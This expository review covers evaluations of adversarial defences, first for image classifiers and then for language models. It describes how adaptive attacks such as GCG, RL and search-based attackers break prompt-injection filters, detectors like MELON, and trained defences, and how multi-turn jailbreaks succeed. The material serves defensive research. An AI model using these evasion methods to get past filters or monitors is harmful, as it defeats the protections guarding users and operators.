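These rules exclude most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, and most of the purifiers. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack measures them reliably. However, the exclusions bias the sample, so a high rank shows only that a model is good among those that AutoAttack can test. Even a sound randomised defence could not appear in the ranking.

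Designers might build models that happen to defeat AutoAttack, so the software flags results that may be unreliable. The maintainers then try adaptive attacks and invite others to do so. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in 2021, stronger tests hardly changed the results. The first model's accuracy was 66.58 per cent under AutoAttack and 66.56 per cent under the best attack known. The models' own designers ran those extra tests, and they had less reason than an outsider to look for a new weakness.

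### Searching for the right adaptation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen case studies that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) argued from the same cases that experts had mostly recombined known techniques, so a program could search the combinations.

The tool Adaptive AutoAttack selects parts from three groups. The first contains eight basic attacks, with options such as random starts, repeated runs and averaging over a defence's random choices. The second changes the attacked network by removing a layer or approximating its derivative, as in backward pass differentiable approximation. The third contains losses, which may use logits or probabilities, target particular labels, or make the network's internal features for an image resemble those of another class.

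The search first chooses how to change the network. It runs a standard attack with each possible replacement or removal and keeps the version that yields the most adversarial examples, counting only those that fool the original defence.

The tool then chooses the attacks. A statistical model proposes settings based on earlier trials, and the tool tries them on a small sample of images. It keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the sample, and repeats until one attack remains. It then removes the images that this attack has broken and searches for a second attack on the rest. If the first attack breaks 60 of 100 images, the second is judged only on the other 40, so a mediocre attack with different strengths may win. Many candidates break the same number of images in a small sample, so the score also includes the classifier's loss to separate them.

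Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. It found 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of them, and was about as strong or slightly stronger on the other 14. Old, weak attacks were sometimes useful because a detector may miss the adversarial examples they produce.

These results weaken the claim that adaptation always needs an expert but do not refute the argument behind it. The tool can only find attacks that can be built from its parts, and a designer who knows those parts can try to build a defence that resists all of them. Yao and colleagues accept this, and leave people to invent new parts while the tool automates the trial and error.

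*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a more limited form of automation, a search for a better way to combine AutoAttack's own components. At the other extreme, *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by language-model agents. An agent can write new code instead of choosing from a fixed set of components, so it could in principle do the expert's whole job.

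### Agents that attack published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this job on real research code. The researchers started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still failed to run after a few hours' work. The final set had 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers also added 24 exercises from a Google course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

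The agent may receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered within the budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its ordinary accuracy. A program can check this without judging the method, so an agent gets no credit for a plausible attack that fails.

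General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in the same order as a human expert. It gets the classifier to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends the attack to many steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, the agent broke 75 per cent of the exercises but only 13 per cent of the real implementations. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real implementations.

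With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable, so it could not attack the other 29. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the complete attack worked on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The low score therefore reflects difficulty with software as well as with security.

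The later failures are more relevant to the dispute over automation. In one case the agent replaced a missing derivative with the sum of the input pixels, which gave it a nonzero but useless gradient. When a defence obfuscated its gradients and the many-step attack failed, the agent never found the right fix. Adding a published attack on the defence to the agent's instructions did not help much.

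Newer models did better. In the July 2025 version of the benchmark paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real implementations. Several agents together broke 87 and 37 per cent. A search found no later scores, so these results don't cover the models of 2026. The maximum possible score is also unknown, because a well-trained classifier may keep more than half its accuracy under any attack within the budget.

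### The record of adversarial training

Few of the early defences have survived this testing, and the most important is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They aimed for security against a *first-order adversary*, an attacker who relies on gradients. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest attacks in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47 per cent the next year with almost the same budget. In 2020, Croce and Hein still counted the method among the few that nobody had defeated.

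These figures are unproven, but very different attacks have reduced accuracy to nearly the same level. The variant with two penalties, ordinary PGD, AutoAttack and a learned optimiser all ended within one percentage point of one another on TRADES. Researchers have also tried new attacks on these models so often that, according to Croce and colleagues, some attacks may fit them too closely. An attack's success on these models may therefore be a poor guide to its success against other defences, but the repeated testing makes a large undiscovered weakness in the models less likely.

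Later models have improved on the original result. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench reached 66.56 per cent in 2021 and 75.28 per cent in 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the entries with classifiers that were not trained to resist attacks. RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model for each collection.

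| Images and budget per pixel value | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best undefended classifier, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All three models use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. AutoAttack came out four years before MeanSparse and was not designed to target it. The models' AutoAttack scores are weaker evidence than the long record of the 2017 model, and an adaptive attack might lower them.

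Robust models are still less accurate than undefended ones on images that have not been attacked. The CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4 per cent of these images, nearly 13 times as many as the best undefended classifier. Part of the difference comes from the design of the networks. Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of an undefended model with the same one.

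Under attack, the CIFAR-10 model classifies about three quarters of the images correctly. This is much better than none, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter will soon find one that the model gets wrong.

### A vote over noisy copies

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack may succeed on more images. A *certified defence* also gives a lower bound, the share of images on which it is proven that no allowed change can succeed.

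Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such a bound for large networks. Randomness alone had not been enough. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that none of the randomised defences it examined could stop white-box attackers. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise too, but it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and the size of the majority gives a guarantee. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

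$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ changes every pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of the winning label. The vote then cannot change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is less than

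$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The radius grows with the noise and with the majority. More noise also makes images harder to classify, which shrinks the majority, so a designer cannot enlarge $R$ just by raising $\sigma$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the classifier labels 920 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The true probability might be lower than 0.92, but a standard calculation shows with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is at least about 0.89. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.89)$ is 1.23, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61.

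To see why no attack can succeed within that radius, consider all the inputs that $f$ labels "cat". Noise around the original image lands among them with probability at least 0.89. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noise shifts by $r$ as well. The attacker would do best if all the inputs labelled "cat" lay on one side of a flat boundary and the shift pointed straight across it. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement is worse for the defender. Even then, the probability of "cat" is still at least

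$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

For $r = 0.3$ this is 0.73, so the prediction is still "cat". It falls to one half at $r = 0.61$, the certified radius. At $r = 0.8$ it is 0.35 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the real classifier may be less fragile than the worst case.

The proof holds however the attacker finds the change, whether she knows every parameter, averages over the noise, trains a recurrent network or searches for any length of time. Even though she chooses her attack after the defence is fixed, no change within the radius can alter the majority vote. The original classifier may still be easy to fool on a single copy.

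A certificate with 99.9 per cent confidence can still be false, because an unlucky draw of noise can make the majority look larger than it is. On average, up to ten in 10,000 such certificates could be false. The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible noise, but a service can only count a sample, so it may have to refuse an answer when the vote is close.

### How much the radius covers

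With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49 per cent of ImageNet test images would be classified correctly under any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, alters each value by only about a third of a brightness level. RobustBench allows changes of up to four levels per value on ImageNet, so the 49 per cent is not directly comparable with the 62.12 per cent in the table.

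The same difficulty appears on CIFAR-10, where moving all 3,072 values by 0.031 produces a change of length 1.72. In the example above, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies would certify a radius of 1.23. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training when the budget was large. However, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), adding adversarial training to smoothing produced the best certified Euclidean radii when researchers introduced the combination. Others have tried different kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

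An attacker who can exceed the certified radius may also be able to make the classifier issue a certificate for the wrong label, as Ghiasi and colleagues' *Shadow Attack* does in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). The attack relies on Euclidean distance being a poor measure of what people notice. Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 may look like a slight shadow, but the change has length 2.77, more than four times the radius in the example.

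*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists the parts of the attack's objective. For a chosen wrong label $\bar y$, the attacker in effect minimises

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,\bar y)+\lambda_c\,C(\delta)+\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)+\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Dissim}(\delta)$$

The first term pushes the image towards the wrong label. The other three, weighted by the constants $\lambda$, penalise large colour changes, sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to the red, green and blue channels. Nothing limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so the attack can move the image far beyond the class boundary, to a point where nearly all noisy copies get the wrong label. Because the majority is so large, the wrong label receives a large certificate.

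*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

The certificate in such a case is valid, because small changes to the submitted image will not alter the label. It does not guarantee that the label is right. Its radius is measured from the submitted image, so a service that receives the image cannot tell how far someone had already altered it. The Shadow Attack paper accepts that its results do not invalidate any certificate, and warns only against treating one as evidence of a correct label.

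## 2023 to 2025: language-model defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

By 2020, nearly all designers of image defences tried some form of adaptive attack. Few designers of language-model defences did the same, and Nasr and colleagues judge that tests of language-model defences were worse in 2025 than tests of image defences had been ten years earlier. Language-model defences address two problems. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in an email, web page or other text, and a model that reads the text follows them. Prompt injection matters most for *agents*, language models that use tools to send messages, change files or make payments.

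### Searching through text

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. As in the film reviews that Papernot and colleagues attacked, an attacker has to replace whole items. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted gradient attacks to language models with *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG). It adds a string $S$ to the attacker's text and looks for the tokens that minimise

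$$-\log P(\text{target} \mid x, S)$$

where $x$ is the rest of the model's input and the target is the beginning of the answer the attacker wants. Gradients suggest replacements for single tokens, and the attack tries many of these and keeps the best. In the original version, 20 tokens took 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. The versions of PGD in AutoAttack run for 100 steps. GCG is also unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that the gradient does not predict.

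Other researchers soon had language models write and revise the attacks. But expert humans still found jailbreaks by trial and error where automated attacks had failed, whereas simple algorithms had always been better than people at attacking image classifiers. Designers of language-model defences therefore had no strong standard test that needed little computation. Many used stored lists of prompts that had worked on another model, or ran a generic attack such as GCG with little computation.

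A stored list of attack prompts is a weak test because designers often develop their defences with the same kinds of examples, and a defence can fit a small collection without stopping new attacks. Attackers also have no reason to choose prompts that resemble those on the list.

### Eight defences on two small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences against prompt injection on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks. In half the cases the injected instruction was to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the rest it was to retrieve private data and send it to the attacker. The two agents ran on small open models, one on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama3-8B. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence.

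Three of the eight defences screened the text that a tool returned. One used a trained classifier, one used a language model that answered yes or no, and one used a *perplexity filter*, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Four changed the agent's input by adding a warning, putting markers around the tool's text, repeating the user's request after the tool's text, or paraphrasing the tool's text. The eighth fine-tuned the agent on attacks that it had resisted.

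GCG was enough for several of these defences once it ran with the defence in place. For the yes-or-no detector, which ran on the same model as the agent, Zhan and colleagues changed the loss to

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detect}}$$

which rewards a string for controlling the agent and for escaping detection. Carlini and Wagner had combined a classifier and a detector in much the same way in 2017. The trained classifier divides text into different tokens from the agent's, so against it the team alternated between the two aims, one step at a time. GCG's strings are usually gibberish, so against the perplexity filter the team used another method, AutoDAN, which produces more natural text. Against paraphrasing, they optimised the text for the paraphraser as well as the agent.

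Without any defence, the plain injected instructions succeeded in 56 per cent of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9 per cent against the Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, and fine-tuning reduced Vicuna's to 12 per cent. The rebuilt attacks succeeded in more than 50 per cent of cases against all eight defences on Vicuna and the six tested on Llama.

Unlike the plain instructions, the rebuilt attacks contained optimised strings and were adapted to the defence, so these results combine the effects of both changes. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated the effects by also testing strings that they had optimised against the undefended agent. The table gives success rates in per cent.

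| Defence | Agent | String optimised without the defence | String optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8 | 54 |

Adaptation added between 26 and 52 percentage points. It should matter most against these two defences, because both were meant to stop optimised strings. In most of the other combinations, too, the strings optimised against a defence did best against it.

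The strings targeted only the agent's first action. The rebuilt attacks on Vicuna succeeded, on average across the defences, in 90 per cent of the direct-harm cases but 68 per cent of the data thefts, which take two actions. Zhan and colleagues did not test combined defences, nor did they test attackers who lacked access to the model's parameters.

### One loop, four attackers

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released their study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested larger models and mostly used attacks that need no gradients. Their threat models cover white-box attackers, and black-box attackers with or without access to the model's scores.

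Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeat the same four steps. They propose candidate texts, score them by trying them on the defended system, select the most promising, and update how they produce the next ones. GCG follows these steps, and so does a person revising a message by hand.

The *gradient attacker* was GCG. They used it against only one defence, because they consider attacks that work directly on text more dependable.

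The *reinforcement-learning attacker* is a language model that writes a candidate, reads the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds in all. It runs 32 such sessions for each target. A training method called GRPO then compares the sessions' best scores $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the text from sessions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the text from the rest less likely. If four sessions score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the values of $A_i$ are −0.58 three times and 1.73 once, so a single lucky attempt strongly influences the attacker's next proposals. Nasr and colleagues also gave this attacker the methods section of each defence's paper.

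The *search attacker* keeps a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reads some of them with their results and writes eight new versions. Another language model rates each version from 1 to 10, which shows how close the failed ones came to succeeding. The pool keeps the best attempts of different lengths and kinds, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Each search can make up to 800 queries.

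The *human attackers* were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement-learning attacker and the search attacker both learn from past attempts by taking them as text input, and the reinforcement-learning attacker also updates its weights. Unlike an LSTM optimiser, neither learns through a recurrent hidden state.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences of four types and attacked each with the methods they expected to work best.

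*Prompting* defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks.

*Training* defences change the model. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign target prompt injection. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated instructions into ordinary training examples and trained the model to prefer answering the user's request over following those instructions.

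*Filters* are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. *Secret-knowledge* defences use a hidden test. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model does not repeat the key.

The table shows attack success rates. Unless otherwise noted, they are shares of 80 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's stored template. A dash means the table gives only the adaptive result.

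| Type | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended agent | 30% | 100% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO (jailbreaks) | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ (forcing a set phrase) | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign (its own 70B model) | 2%, as its designers reported | 96% |
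| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | almost no attacks missed, as its designers reported | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The three training defences failed for the same reason as image classifiers trained on precomputed attacks, which did not withstand attacks computed against the trained model. Most of the successful attacks on these defences imitated messages from the system. Attackers could fool a filter and the agent together, a weakness the filters shared with the image detectors of 2017. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of harmless text.

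PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also blocked a lot of harmless text. The Gemini agent completed 39 per cent of ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74 per cent without a defence. This strictness may explain some of PIGuard's lead over the other filters, although Protect AI reduced performance on ordinary tasks just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show how a stored attack can mislead even before anyone adds a defence.

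| Defence with GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed | Stored attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without these defences, so testing with it could not show whether a defence helped. The search attack was also least successful on this model. Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped against it, although the search ran only once per task and its results vary considerably between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect several parallel runs to raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

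### What knowing the defence adds

MELON can be used to measure how much attackers gain from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the text that the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from that text and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

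On Llama-3.3-70B, the stored attack succeeded against MELON in 23 per cent of tasks. The search attack succeeded in 76 per cent without any information about the defence. It found some texts that happened to trigger the harmful call only in the normal run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the search the MELON paper and implementation details. It soon produced instructions that applied only when the user's real request was present, and succeeded in 95 per cent of tasks.

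Knowledge of the defence therefore added 19 percentage points, or about 15 of the 80 tasks, while the search had added 53. Like PGD with its default settings, the uninformed search uses feedback from the defended model but is not redesigned for the defence. Most of the gap between the published test and the final result came from replacing a stored text with a search. The comparison covers one defence on one model, and the 19 points are uncertain because results varied between runs. Knowledge mattered more for the perplexity filter that Zhan and colleagues tested, where strings optimised without the filter succeeded in only about a quarter of cases.

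### People against automated search

Human attackers and the search attacker both tried the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them after 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The participants achieved the 100 per cent as a group. Several hundred people usually tried each scenario, while the search had a single run without a restart. If 400 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, at most 2.4 per cent of submissions succeeded on any model.

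The group result is still the relevant one for a public service that thousands of people can attack, since one of them may share a method that works. The organisers also made the participants' task harder by not telling them which defences were in use and by replacing the models' names with pseudonyms. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence. They suggest that designers with smaller budgets spend some time trying to break the defence by hand and make it easy for others to try.

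### How much the success rates mean

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the attack success rates come from different benchmarks and cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. For example, the 100 per cent rate against StruQ is for making a model produce a set phrase, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

The attackers also had generous resources. A task counted as lost if any of up to 800 attempts succeeded, whereas the stored attack had one attempt. The search attacker could also read each filter's confidence score, which a real service need not reveal. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken with a day's computation on a cluster of processors. But such a defence may still slow an attacker down. Successful searches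 needed a median of 14 queries against Llama-3.3-70B, 37 against Meta-SecAlign (a version of the same model), and 93 against Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard added, though that combination still lost 64 per cent of tasks. The medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the difference.

Automated scoring can produce false successes. In the attack on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not show a real weakness in the defence. An attacker can also fool the models that judge whether an answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. An agent's actions are easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent made the harmful tool call.

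They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios the injected text could not have changed the plan. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knew whether defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

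### How designers responded

The 2026 revision of Meta-SecAlign, by Chen and colleagues, still reports a success rate of 1.9 per cent for AgentDojo's stored attack, but it accepts that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cites Nasr and colleagues. Besides stored attacks, Chen and colleagues had tested the model against GCG on another benchmark. Meta-SecAlign reduced GCG's success rate from 98.1 to 47.1 per cent, which already suggested that the figure of 1.9 per cent was too optimistic.

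Two of the designers then worked on a successor with a different training signal. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) first applied the Meta-SecAlign method to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. A combination of six stored attacks succeeded in 28.9 per cent of cases, and a basic adaptive attack in 5.5 per cent. PISmith, which trains a language model to attack one target, succeeded in 94.0 per cent, almost as often as against the undefended model. A designer who ran only the basic attack could have claimed to have tested adaptively and still missed nearly all the successful attacks.

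Peng and colleagues suspected that Meta-SecAlign's training gave too little detail, because it treats a whole answer as good or bad even when the answer completes the user's task and also obeys the injected instruction. Their method scores each token the model writes by the probability the original model assigns it when the injection is absent, so tokens that follow the injection score lower than those that serve the user's task. With this method, PISmith's success rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

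Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed both the loss and the training attacks. One of their co-authors, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search attack for the study by Nasr and colleagues. Let $o(x)$ be the probability a model gives to the correct answer on input $x$, divided by the probability it gives to the answer the attacker wants. The loss behind Meta-SecAlign is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{o_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})}{o_0(x_{\text{inj}})}\right)$$

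where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\beta$ is a constant, $o_\theta$ belongs to the model in training, $o_0$ belongs to the original, undefended model, and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is an input with an injection. The loss rewards the model for improving on the original model, but on such inputs the original is easy to beat. SecPO replaces $o_0(x_{\text{inj}})$ with $o_0(x_{\text{clean}})$, the original model's ratio on the same input without the injection.

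Suppose the original model's ratio is 4 on the clean input and 0.25 on the injected input, and training has so far raised the new model's ratio on the injected input to 2. With $\beta = 1$, the old loss gives this example a weight of 0.11 in the next update, because 2 is already eight times 0.25. The new loss gives it a weight of 0.67, because 2 is still only half of 4. Training with the new loss therefore concentrates on the injections that changed the original model's behaviour most.

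Chen and colleagues used a language model to search for strong injections to train on, trying up to 240 candidates per example and keeping the best. This is closer to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues than Meta-SecAlign was, since Meta-SecAlign used simple insertions. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues, with 800 attempts per task, succeeded on 8.8 per cent of AgentDojo tasks against the new model, compared with 78.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3 per cent. On ordinary tasks, the new model did about as well as the undefended one. The designers ran these tests themselves, and an outsider might find an attack unlike those used in training, but the tests did include an attack that had broken their previous defence.

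Other designers have also begun to test their defences with this kind of search. In the tests for *SpanGuard* (2026), a defence that locates instructions in untrusted text, an evolutionary search succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases and a greedy search in none. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, an independent developer's account of his own detectors, Munirathinam (2026) reports that one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks when the attacker did not know about it and none of 20 when the attacker did.

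## From 2025: persistent attackers and the defences that held against them

The search attack in the designers' tests of SecPO had up to 800 attempts per task. An attacker with a single attempt would presumably have succeeded less often, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

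$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 99 per cent in 500.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker who sees how one attempt failed can improve the next. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and grows by 0.1 percentage points after every failure. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then 99.8 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if it had stayed at 1 per cent per attempt. Differences between targets lower the chance of success over repeated attempts. Suppose half of all tasks have a 2 per cent chance per attempt and the other half resist every attempt. The average for one attempt is again 1 per cent, but attacks succeed on only 43 per cent of tasks within 100 attempts, and further attempts cannot raise that above 50 per cent.

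The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of Anthropic's model by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with 10 and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been higher, at 38 per cent with 10 and 99 per cent with 100. The attackers may still have learned from their failures, since something else could have lowered the success rate and partly hidden the gains. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

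### What developers report

Some developers now publish such measurements in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lists 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, all of which failed. The card also gives results for the model operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent after one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent.

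*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports results for a range of models against attackers who had up to 15 attempts. The table adds the figure for Opus 4.8 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
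| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

The Opus 5 card reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported that, before safeguards, an attacker who adapted in real time succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5 per cent of attempts across 129 browser environments. The two results are comparable only if Anthropic tested both models without safeguards and with equally strong attackers. Comparing developers is harder still, because the robustness score of 0.963 that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, where higher is better, covers known attacks and does not measure resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

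Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts to attack one AI assistant were no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. They also do not rule out success by equally skilled attackers. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, all 6,000 would fail about 5 per cent of the time, and another 6,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

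### Attackers that keep a record

Today's automated attackers are mostly transformer language models with a record of past attempts, not RNNs. *PISmith* (2026) divides prompt injection attacks into stored attacks, searches, and attacks trained by reinforcement learning. An LSTM must compress its history into a fixed-length list of numbers, whereas a search program can keep every attempt in full and return to one from hundreds of steps earlier.

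He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. It can describe an attacker who knows the defence, or one who refines an attack by repeatedly querying the target. The first search that Nasr and colleagues ran against MELON was adaptive only in the second sense, because it used its standard instructions and had no information about the defence.

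### Attacks spread over a conversation

A user who wants a forbidden answer can also persist within one conversation, rephrasing a refused request or building up to it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes a May 2026 study by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations.

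Attacks on most models succeeded more often when they ran over several turns of conversation. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 to 73 per cent, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold to nearly 25 per cent. Rates against Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11 and 16 per cent. The highest multi-turn rate was 88 per cent, against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that rate roughly in half, so results from one configuration may not apply to another.

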